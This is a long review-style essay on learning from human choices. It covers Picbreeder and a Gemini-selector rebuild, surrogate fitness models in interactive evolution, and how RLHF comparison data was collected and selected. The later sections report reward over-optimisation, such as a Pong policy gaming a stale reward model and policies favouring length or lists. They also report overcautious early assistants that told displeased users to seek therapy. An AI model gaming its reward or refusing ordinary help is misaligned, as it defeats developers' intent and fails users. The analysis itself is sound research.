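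The best rival explanation is that the search failed because of its method rather than its fixed target. NEAT had to find both the structure of the network and the strengths of its connections through random changes. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right structure for the simplest image, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) later used a fixed target too, and reproduced the skull almost exactly with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the error. They first had to convert the Picbreeder network into a larger, layered one because gradient descent failed on the original structure. So the skull can be reproduced with a fixed target, although such a target may well mislead a search that uses mutation and selection.

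The comparison with Picbreeder's users also puts the program at a disadvantage, because nobody had asked them for a skull. Producing a particular image is much less likely than producing some image, just as a dealer always deals some hand of thirteen cards but almost never one she named beforehand. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They reply that an evolutionary method should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one. That standard is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test whether a method meets it.

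### Gemini as the selector

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Ten copies of the model worked in parallel on a shared archive. Each session began with a sample of 100 published images, a fifth of them random and the rest chosen by rating, branching or date, much as on the original front page. The model could branch one of these or start from scratch. It then selected from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one image. Separate copies of the model supplied the ratings.

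In early trials the model tended to publish almost immediately and stop, so the team set a fixed session length. They describe the agents as having no explicit objective, but the prompt told the model to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects, an instruction Picbreeder's users did not have.

To measure variety, the team converted every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lay close together. They picked 100 widely spaced images and found the smallest radius at which equal spheres around them would cover the whole archive. That radius is the archive's visual coverage. Semantic coverage applies the same method to captions that Gemini wrote for the images. Semantic recall measures how closely the archive's images match 1,824 nouns for common objects. Tree balance is higher when branching is spread evenly over the family tree.

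| Selector | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 | 0.363 |
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, a quarter of its selections replaced at random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 | 0.540 |

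The Gemini figures are averages over six runs of 2,000 sessions. With standard settings, Gemini's archive was barely more varied than one produced by random choice, though its images looked more like real objects. It often contained dozens of near-copies of the same form, probably because all ten selectors were the same model and tended to choose the same images. Fatigue can't explain the repetition, since a model doesn't get bored.

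Earle and colleagues had another model write 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as a taste for images that evoke campfire smoke, and gave one at random to the selector in each session. Variety increased and tree balance roughly doubled, from 0.235 to 0.476, although the rules for displaying published images hadn't changed. Much of the concentration on a few lineages therefore came from the selectors' shared taste, not from the display alone. This finding applies to Gemini and may not hold for people.

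Shared taste can also fill the top-rated list with one kind of image. In one run where the model could see its last ten steps, soda-can lids with perfect scores took every place on the list, according to the project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes.

With 1,000 personalities, Gemini's semantic coverage slightly exceeded that of the human archive, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. Between 10 and 20% of these Gemini images were dense, unreadable patterns, which raise the coverage score because they are unlike anything else. Earle and colleagues still judge the human archive to be more diverse and evocative. They base this on their own impressions and recommend a controlled study with human judges as a better test.

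### What selection left inside the networks

Picbreeder's users chose among images, but their choices may also have shaped the networks that generated them. Each screen showed images produced by mutated versions of a network. If those images were garbled, the user had nothing worth selecting and the lineage was likely to end. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes lead to varied and meaningful new images.

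Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the original skull network with the one they had trained to draw the same skull. Every unit in these networks computes a value for each pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the pictures became symmetrical in an early layer, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were disorderly patchworks, with no symmetry until the final layer.

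The researchers then varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection opened the skull's mouth and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a connection distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's tidy organisation a unified factored representation and the trained network's messy one a fractured entangled representation. They suspect that large language models also have fractured entangled representations. In one example they give, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese.

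Kumar and colleagues note that Huizinga and colleagues found in 2018 that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder. The comparison with trained networks covers only three images: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. The butterfly showed the same contrast, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the trained version's activity as asymmetrical and unrelated to the butterfly's main structures. But these images are well-known successes from an archive of thousands, so the sample is small and unrepresentative. The researchers also chose which connections to illustrate, although they published results for all of them.

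Lehman and Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors, tested whether the difference had practical consequences. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of an image, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest of the image. The damage was substantially smaller in the Picbreeder networks, provided that the variation suited the way the network was organised.

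In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) consider the earlier evidence limited because Picbreeder's images are synthetic products of a process that people curated. They kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its connection strengths at random and retrained it with gradient descent, which brought back some of the tidy, symmetrical organisation. They also found that the best number of layers differed for each image. Part of the contrast that Kumar and colleagues found may therefore come from the networks' structure rather than from how they learned. Picbreeder still deserves some credit for that structure, since it emerged as users bred the images.

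The networks in Gemini's archive also grew through NEAT, but without human selectors. When Earle and colleagues varied a connection in the network for a skull from one of their runs, the image changed smoothly and usually remained a skull, but no connection neatly opened its mouth or closed an eye. The smoothness may come from NEAT, while human choice may have contributed to the separate controls for such features. But they examined only one skull, which was cruder than the original, so the difference could also be due to the image itself.

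## Replacing the person with a model learned from choices

The researchers who rebuilt Picbreeder in 2026 replaced its users with a general-purpose AI model. Two decades earlier, researchers in interactive evolution had tried to reduce an individual designer's work by training a model on her own picks and having it do part of the judging. Similar models later let developers train systems that need far more judgements than any person could make.

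### Turning picks into a synthetic score

*Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) proposed such a model for interactive genetic algorithms (iGAs), a common form of interactive evolution. The University of Illinois' patent on the method, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, gives the details. In the simplest version, the designer sees two candidates at a time and either picks one or says she can't choose.

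Suppose she compares four lamps in a knockout. A beats B, C beats D, and A then beats C. These picks put A first and C above D, but the order is only partial because she hasn't compared B with C or D. The program needs a complete order, so it gives each lamp a point for every lamp it beats and subtracts a point for every lamp that beats it, whether directly or through a chain of picks. A then has 3 points, C has 0, B has -1 and D has -2.

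Part of this order is guesswork, since B lost only to the winner. Suppose the designer's real order is A, B, C, D. If the first round had paired A with C and B with D, the same counting rule would have produced exactly that order. So the pairing affects the ranking before the program trains any model.

The program next uses support vector regression to fit a formula that predicts each lamp's rank from its genes. With this formula it can compute a score, called synthetic fitness, for any lamp, including lamps nobody has seen. It quickly breeds new lamps on its own, using the score to select among them, and then shows the designer the most promising ones. Her next picks extend the partial order, and the cycle repeats.

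According to the patent, a useful score has to preserve the order of the designer's picks and also extend beyond the candidates she has judged. Averaging the ratings of the most similar candidates can fail to do either. Suppose larger numbers are better and she has rated 40, 42 and 45 at their true values. An unrated 41 would get the average of those ratings, 42.3, so the program would rank it above 42. An average also never exceeds the best rating so far, so the program would not favour 46 over 45. A formula that adds up a weighted contribution from each gene can avoid both problems.

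The University of Illinois patent gives a three- to sevenfold reduction in evaluations as an example of the saving. This measures the reduction in work, not how much longer a designer could continue. The saving also depends on keeping the knockout tournament small. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues point out in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that a knockout among 100 candidates takes 99 comparisons.

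Contradictory picks show up as loops, the circular preferences that no set of scores can fit. The patent suggests using these loops to detect fatigue, then warning the designer or discounting the results. But a loop could equally mean that she has changed her mind, which the patent lists as a separate problem. A single knockout can't contain a loop, because a losing candidate doesn't appear again. The check works only if the program uses some of her limited comparisons on candidates she has already judged.

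Other researchers tried to predict scores for users in general. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems* reports that a system of four simple rules, tested on designs for a tiny vibrating machine part, predicted users' scores correctly 77% of the time. The paper equates this with a 51% reduction in human effort. Four machine-learning models did well in validation tests but couldn't match the rules on data from users, because people scored the designs so differently. A model of a single designer avoids that problem but can learn only from that designer's choices.

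### Which candidates to show

When a program keeps many candidates but shows the designer only a few, it needs a way to choose which ones to show. Quiroz and colleagues tested this with a population of 100, from which the designer saw nine at a time and picked the best. The program then estimated a score for every other candidate from its similarity to the pick.

They used a simulated user and an artificial task. Each candidate was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the user always picked the string with the most ones. The program received only the pick, and gave each string a point for every place where it matched that pick. Under this rule, a perfect string of 100 ones gets only 57 points if the user's pick has 57 ones, while an exact copy of the pick gets 100. The score therefore can't reward a string for being better than the latest pick. The search advances because breeding around that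 pick produces, by chance, some strings with more ones, which the user can then choose.

The team compared four ways of choosing which nine strings to show on screen: the nine highest-scoring, the five highest and four lowest, nine at random, or one from each of nine clusters, for variety. They also varied how many generations the program bred between picks. Each run ended after 20 picks, so longer gaps gave the program more generations without requiring more picks from the user. The table gives the average number of ones in the best string, over 30 runs. A random string has 50 ones on average.

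| Generations per pick | Highest nine | Highest and lowest | Random nine | Varied nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| 20 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 79.0 |

Showing the highest-scoring strings worked best when the user picked in every generation. When the user picked only every 10 or 20 generations, a random or varied selection worked better. By then the population had converged on the last pick, so the highest-scoring strings were probably close copies of it and gave the user little to choose between.

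Mistakes made the difference larger. When the researchers added a random error, typically about two ones in size, to what the user saw, the result at a gap of five fell from 76.3 to 67.0 for the highest nine, but only from 77.2 to 72.2 for the random nine. After a bad pick, a screen of high scorers contains more strings like it, while a varied screen lets the user correct the mistake. With errors of typically about five ones, no strategy scored above 66.

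Results also improved with more strings on the screen. They were worse with six than with nine, and better with 12 or 18, but a screen of 18 has twice as many strings to look through as a screen of nine.

Asking for the worst string as well as the best helped slightly when the user picked in every generation, but at a gap of 20, with a random screen, it lowered the result from 78.6 to 69.4. The scoring rule may explain the drop. A string gained one point wherever it matched the best string and another wherever it differed from the worst. Where the best and worst had the same digit, every string got one point, whatever its own digit was. Those places had no effect on selection, so their digits could drift at random until the next pick.

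Quiroz and colleagues claim a tenfold reduction in user feedback. Showing the highest nine candidates in every generation did as well with 20 picks as an ordinary search did with 200 ratings. But a user would still have to look at 180 candidates, only 10% fewer than 200. How much effort this saves depends on whether looking or rating is more tiring, which can't be determined with a simulated user. The stronger result is that extra breeding between picks improved the outcome without showing the user more candidates.

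### A similar loop in robotics

Roboticists developed much the same loop for robots whose behaviour was hard to demonstrate or score, such as members of a swarm. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot show an expert one behaviour at a time. The expert ranked each behaviour against earlier ones, and the program learned a score from the rankings and searched for a behaviour that would score better. In a simulated maze with a simulated expert, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that consulted the expert about every candidate.

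In *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers made the program choose its next demonstration by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. For each candidate behaviour, the program estimated what it would learn if the expert preferred it and if she didn't. On two simulated tasks, after about 15 rankings, it performed as well as a method that started from an expert's own demonstration.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this approach up to neural networks. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as *APRIL* and *Programming by Feedback* (2014), a later paper by the *APRIL* group (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues).

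This work and interactive evolution look like parallel attempts to get more use out of a few human choices. The citations don't support calling this work a descendant of interactive evolution. Christiano and colleagues cite Picbreeder, as well as papers on machine learning in evolutionary design and on breeding the behaviour of Super Mario characters, but only as examples of optimising with human preferences outside reinforcement learning. They don't cite Llorà's paper. Neither of the two earlier robotics papers cites interactive evolution, though Akrour and colleagues did use an evolutionary algorithm to search for behaviours.

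### Teaching by comparing clips

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the task's true score. They ran three processes at the same time. The policy tried to earn a high score from a reward model. People compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The reward model was continually trained on their answers, and the policy was then trained on its updated scores.

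The contractors who compared the clips first read a brief description of the task and a guide to good and bad behaviour. They could choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The team counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the "can't tell" answers. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores went into the Bradley-Terry formula.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true score. A contractor usually answered in three to five seconds, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. The researchers also used 900 comparisons of their own to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour that had no ready-made score.

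Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy improved substantially on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The team suggest that short clips of that game may be too confusing to judge. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of error-free simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers.

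Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap: human error, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the answers on a few stages of training. They don't measure these causes separately or report a comparison of early and late answers, so the gap isn't evidence of fatigue. Each result with human answers also comes from a single run.

### Allowing for random answers

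The plain Bradley-Terry formula treats an answer against a large difference in score as almost impossible. People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. A random answer picks either clip with equal probability, so the chance of choosing A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (the Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

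Suppose A's total score is 5 points higher than B's. The plain formula gives B a 0.7% chance of winning, and the allowance raises it to 5.6%. If the contractor chooses B, the allowance reduces the penalty in training from 5.0 to 2.9. With a gap of 10 points, it reduces the penalty from 10.0 to 3.0. However large the gap, the penalty for one wrong click never exceeds about 3.0, so the click can't pull the scores very far.

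The allowance fits slips that are equally likely in either direction. It does not correct for a preference that all the contractors share, such as a liking for clips with more movement. It is also the same for every answer. If a contractor answered at random 2% of the time in the first hour and 18% in the second, the allowance would be right on average if both hours had the same number of answers, but the model would give too much weight to the later ones.

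### Choosing questions by disagreement

Even at four seconds a comparison, nobody could compare more than a small fraction of the possible clips. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, each on a different random sample of the answers. For every pair they planned to show, they drew ten candidate pairs and had each model predict which clip in each a person would prefer. They then showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

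Suppose the three models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the rater will choose the first clip in a pair. They disagree so strongly that the rater's answer will show at least one of them is badly wrong. For another pair, all three predict 50%. Because they agree that the choice is close, an answer would probably improve them less.

This can save comparisons, but it deliberately makes the option sets unrepresentative. People see the pairs the models disagree about, whether or not they matter much to the finished policy. The three models also learn from overlapping samples of the same answers. If none of those answers covers a certain situation, all three may make the same mistake about it, and because they agree, the program won't select pairs from that situation for people to compare.

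To test the disagreement rule, the researchers replaced it with random choice. They call the rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, which is closer to what *APRIL* did. The experiments show that comparisons can train a policy, but not that disagreement is a reliable way to choose them.

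### When nobody looks again

In the most revealing test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training and let the policy continue without further feedback. In the main experiments, people kept comparing new clips as the policy improved, though less and less often. For Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips didn't outweigh new ones.

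The results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained policy mostly misses the ball, so early clips probably contain many lost points and very few won ones. A model trained only on such clips can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good.

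The researchers ran this test with simulated answers that were always correct, so rater fatigue or carelessness can't explain the failure. The clips didn't represent what the policy would later do. This is a clear case of selection bias from the option sets alone, although the evidence comes from a video game and only a few runs.

It is also an example of reward over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score from the reward model after the score no longer reflects what people want. In interactive evolution, fatigue limits this danger because the designer sees where the search is going and stops after perhaps 400 images. Replacing her with a reward model removes that limit, so the search can continue for as long as the developers are willing to pay for computing.

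A full Atari run lasted 50 million time steps. In the 5,500 comparisons, people saw only about 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of that total.

A longer search is more likely to find the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one output in a thousand is worthless but gets a top score. If a program draws outputs at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, its chance of drawing at least one of these worthless outputs is as follows.

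| Outputs scored | Chance of including a worthless top scorer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning can find high-scoring outputs faster than random sampling, because once the policy has found one, training makes similar outputs more likely.

A single mistake can also have a wider effect when a model replaces the person. A designer who clicks the wrong image affects one generation and can correct the mistake on the next screen, if it still includes a better image. In a reward model's training data, the same mistake can shift the scores of all similar outputs in the same direction. The policy then trains on a systematic error, even though the person's original mistake was random.

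Developers can make the reward model less sensitive to individual answers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a model that learned from only a few thousand pairs of clips. To stop it from fitting them too closely, the researchers added random noise to its input and penalised large scores. These measures reduce the harm from a few odd answers, but they add no information about situations that no clip showed.

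That requires someone to look at what the policy is doing now. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. Llorà's method has a similar safeguard, because it returns the best-scoring candidates to the designer. If the score has led the search to bad candidates, she can reject them and correct the model.

Some recent language models don't have this safeguard in the same form. The AI judge for NVIDIA's Nemotron models of 2025 and 2026 learned partly from old choices between other models' answers, which makes it similar to the failed Pong test. The risk is probably smaller, because the Pong reward model had to learn everything from its clips, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about what makes an answer useful. But the old choices still can't show what people would think of a new kind of answer.

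A model that replaces a person can narrow a search if its taste is fixed, even if nobody has trained it on users' picks. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, Gemini's taste for soda-can lids had this effect. A person would probably have got bored and started looking for something else, so boredom can help keep a search varied, though it can also make raters careless.

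## Which answers raters were shown when language models were trained

The Pong player failed because people had compared only clips of its early, clumsy play. Chat models can fail in the same way, because their reward models learn from answers that raters have already read and then score answers from a newer policy. Three developers have published enough about their early data collection to show which answers the raters saw and, in part, who the raters were.

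### Three collections from 2022 and 2023

InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's raters chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose between two answers at each turn. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger collection of comparisons by Meta, whose raters wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the chat model.

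| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Mostly models trained on written examples | One large model at three stages of development | Two variants of the chat model per prompt |
| Answers shown at once | 4 to 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Size | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Raters | About 40 contractors | Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data | A growing pool of people who had passed four tests |
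| Published agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between researchers and raters | 0.37 to 0.55 on another scale, from separate tests of finished models |
| New comparisons as the policy changed | Some | Roughly weekly, for about five weeks at the end | 14 weekly batches |

In the first 86,000 or so of Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons, raters saw answers from a model that had not yet been trained on any comparisons. For another 54,000, the model usually wrote 16 answers at a time, and raters saw the ones that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000, or 14%, involved models trained with reinforcement learning.

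A few people made many of the comparisons. If Anthropic's 20 most prolific raters kept their 80% share throughout the project, they made about 6,500 comparisons each. OpenAI spread the work over about 40 contractors but usually collected only one judgement per comparison. This kept costs down but left no way to tell whether a second person would have agreed.

The companies also chose their raters differently. Anthropic kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the untested assumption that people who wrote well would also judge well. Meta required applicants to match its staff's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions in one of its four tests, and OpenAI also considered agreement with its researchers when screening applicants. Such tests exclude careless people, but also careful people who disagree with the staff.

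Some developers left some of the raters' comparisons out of the reward model's training data. Anthropic left out every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference. Meta left out the safety comparisons in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. Some of those raters' choices were surely mistakes, but if raters sometimes rejected a safe answer because it was useless, the reward model could not learn that from the remaining data.

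### Agreement depends on the pairs

The two percentages in the table measure different things, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic had worse raters than OpenAI. OpenAI compared its raters with each other, while Anthropic compared its raters with its own researchers, on about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample.

Agreement also depends on which pairs raters compare. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project, reports that the least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same policy, and the easiest were a weaker model's summary and a reference summary. A developer could therefore raise its agreement figure without changing its raters, by showing them less similar answers.

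Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had taken no screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. The two groups may have judged answer pairs of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't mean that screening made raters less consistent.

Raters can share a fairly strong preference and still disagree some of the time. If 84% of raters preferred the same answer for every pair of answers, two random raters would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Real pairs vary, so 73% agreement probably reflects a mix of pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and pairs that divide raters almost evenly.

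Meta's raters had to choose one of two answers, but could add that it was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. They did so far more often in the later batches. Meta attributes this to better models, which often made both answers good. The average answer also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), Meta asked for harder prompts, and new raters joined. Tired raters might produce the same pattern, but given these other changes, the trend is not evidence of fatigue. The trend did affect the final dataset, because the last three of the 14 batches supplied 45% of all comparisons.

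### When raters chose the worse answer

In Anthropic's interface, the chosen answer became part of the conversation, so each choice influenced what the rater saw next. Interactive evolution is similar, except that a chat continues from only one chosen answer at a time. When raters looked for helpful answers, the conversations tended to improve over time.

For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. This let them explore how badly the model could behave, but it also meant that after the first turn, the model was usually replying in a conversation that had already become harmful. The data contained many answers to avoid but few examples of the model responding skilfully to a harmful request, such as by explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it.

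A policy can score well on such data by refusing. Some of Anthropic's early policies went further and told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly corrected it by using more of the helpful prompts. Raters who followed their instructions perfectly could still leave out the answers the policy most needed to learn from. Bai and colleagues recommend that other developers ask raters for the best answer instead.

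### What developers have published since

Companies have disclosed less about some later collections. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, found no figures for the size of Anthropic's human preference data after the 2022 paper. For Claude 2, its 2023 model, Anthropic said only that it had added some non-English human feedback.

Academic collections are usually smaller but easier to inspect. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues collected human choices on five sets of 100 answer pairs to test reward models rather than train them. For four of the sets, they recruited 300 people per set in the United States and Britain through the research platform Prolific. Participants could choose either answer or call a tie, and they had to explain their decision in writing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

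Each set needed only 300 judgements, and nobody could make more than three of them, so fatigue is very unlikely to have affected the results. The answers were much less varied than the raters, because they all came from one model, GPT-4o.

Researchers still use old comparison data. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022.

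### Why old comparisons mislead

Suppose that an early policy writes answers of 50 to 300 words, and that raters usually prefer the longer ones because the short ones leave things out. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct for answers in that range. Further training then pushes the policy towards answers of 900 words, which score higher still. A rater might find such an answer tiresome, but nobody has compared an answer of 900 words with one of 300, so the data doesn't show at what length raters stop preferring longer answers. A few comparisons between answers of 300 and 900 words would help correct this, but more comparisons between short answers would not.

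Bai and colleagues give an example of reward models scoring answers unlike those they were trained on. The models had learned only from model-written answers, but Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies themselves to a question about how American presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing, while the other was detailed and confident but contained errors, such as the wrong number of electoral votes needed to win. The reward models scored the incorrect reply much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may have misjudged the replies because people had written them. Another explanation is that raters had often rewarded confident detail without checking it. Raters also often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

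Anthropic looked for weaknesses in its reward models by splitting raters' comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. It then trained a policy to score highly on the first reward model and used the second to check the scores. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model's were higher. The policy had evidently begun to exploit peculiarities of the first model. But both halves contained the same kinds of answers, so this check can miss a mistake that both models make about a kind of answer found in neither half.

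Better answers can also be harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy for answers from the original model, 70% for the selected answers and 67% for answers from the later policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. Unfamiliarity is not the obvious reason, because the reward model had been trained on all three groups. New comparisons therefore train the reward model on the right kind of answer, but each may give a weaker signal.

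### A test with equal amounts of data

Anthropic's policies improved after it began collecting fresh comparisons, but by then it also had more data and better training settings. To test whether the newer answers themselves had helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons between the original model's answers. The other's learned from the same total number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

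This is good evidence that newer comparisons helped, because the amount of data can't explain the difference. It doesn't show that on-policy data works best alone, since a third of the mixture came from the original model and another third from that model's best answers out of 16. Only the last third came from models trained with reinforcement learning, and those were earlier policies, not the one in training.

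Other things differed besides the answers. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their raters probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data. Each policy was also trained partly on the prompts from its own set of comparisons. The result comes from only one training run of each kind.

### The case for keeping old comparisons

Old comparisons contain mistakes that a better policy no longer makes. If the current policy never insults anyone, raters will never see an insult, and a reward model that learns only from their latest choices isn't trained to give insults a low score. Reinforcement learning could then teach the policy to insult people again.

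Meta started with comparisons from public datasets because its own data were not ready. It kept about 1.5 million of them, slightly more than it had collected itself, because it saw no harm from including them. *Llama 2* suggests that they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the language model to exploit. After trying several mixtures, Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on equal amounts of its own helpfulness data and all the other data. Its comparisons with other reward models don't isolate the public data's contribution.

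Meta had a related problem when it trained one version of the policy only on answers from the previous version. The new version got worse at some things, including rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. The policy was trained to imitate these answers, whereas the reward model is trained on comparisons, so the result supports keeping old comparisons only by analogy.

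A policy's own answers can also be too alike. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, so they put several versions of their policy in front of raters at the same time. Public datasets are another source of variety. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists variety and ease of obtaining the data as advantages of using data collected independently of the current model.

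*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds and trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had. For direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy without a reward model's scores, Meta used only the latest batches. A plausible reason is that a reward model has to recognise bad answers of every kind, while direct preference optimisation changes the probabilities of the answers in the data. Comparing two answers that the current policy would almost never write may therefore do little to improve it.

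### Choosing which pairs to label

Raters can read only a small fraction of the answers a language model can produce, so developers want to show them the most informative pairs. In active selection, the developer generates several answers to each prompt and shows raters the pairs on which two or more reward models disagree most. Christiano and colleagues tried this idea on video clips in 2017 and found that choosing by disagreement did not always beat choosing at random.

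The saving can be large. Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits, where one bit is the information gained from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose two reward models are equally likely to be right, and the developer wants to find out which one is.

| Chance that the rater chooses A, according to the two models | Information about which model is right |
|---|---|
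| 90% and 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 90% and 80% | 0.014 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 0 bits |

A comparison of the first kind is worth more than 30 of the second. In the third case the models agree, so the rater's choice can't help the developer choose between them. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that one of the models is right and that pairs on which they disagree so sharply are easy to find.

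Evidence that active selection reduces the number of labels needed in practice is harder to find. Oprea and Bâra include the method in their review of recent work on reward models but don't say how many labels it saves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not report comparing it with random selection in their three early collections, so those collections can't show whether it works better for language models.

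A simpler rule selects pairs that are closely matched. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the public site where visitors vote on the answers of two anonymous models, reports that the site concentrates votes on models with similar performance. This makes sense for a ranking, because similar models take more votes to tell apart. About a dozen votes are enough to distinguish a 75% win rate from an even split with reasonable confidence, while a 52% win rate takes about 2,500 for the same confidence.

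Always showing raters the closest pairs of answers could waste money on training data, because many of their choices would be little better than random. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when the rater saw a negligible difference or was unsure. Meta argues that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the language model. Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree avoids this waste only if the models can predict when raters would be undecided.

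### Features that come along with quality

If the better answers in a set of comparisons share a feature unrelated to their quality, a model trained on the set can learn to favor that feature, even when the set is large and recent. This is more likely when the paired answers come from different models, because each model's answers tend to have a distinct style.

Suppose a developer pairs answers from an old model and a new one. Raters prefer the new model's answer 80% of the time because it is more accurate. The new model happens to write 80% of its answers as lists, while the old model writes 20% of its answers that way. The raters don't care about lists, and neither model's lists are better or worse than its other answers.

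In 64% of the pairs, only the new model's answer is a list. In 4%, only the old model's is. So when exactly one of the answers is a list, the list wins with probability

(0.64 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2) / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.76

If both answers came from the same model, the list would win half the time. Hitchhiking in interactive evolution works the same way, except that here the unwanted feature enters the reward model. The reward model may then give points to any list, even an inaccurate one, and the policy can score higher by writing lists without becoming more accurate.

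A reward model can come to rely on lists and length because they are easy to detect, while accuracy is often hard to check. Meta drew its answers from two models to make them more diverse, and the case for mixing data shows that diversity has benefits. A developer can weaken the association between lists and better answers by also including pairs from the same model, or pairs in which the worse answer has the list.

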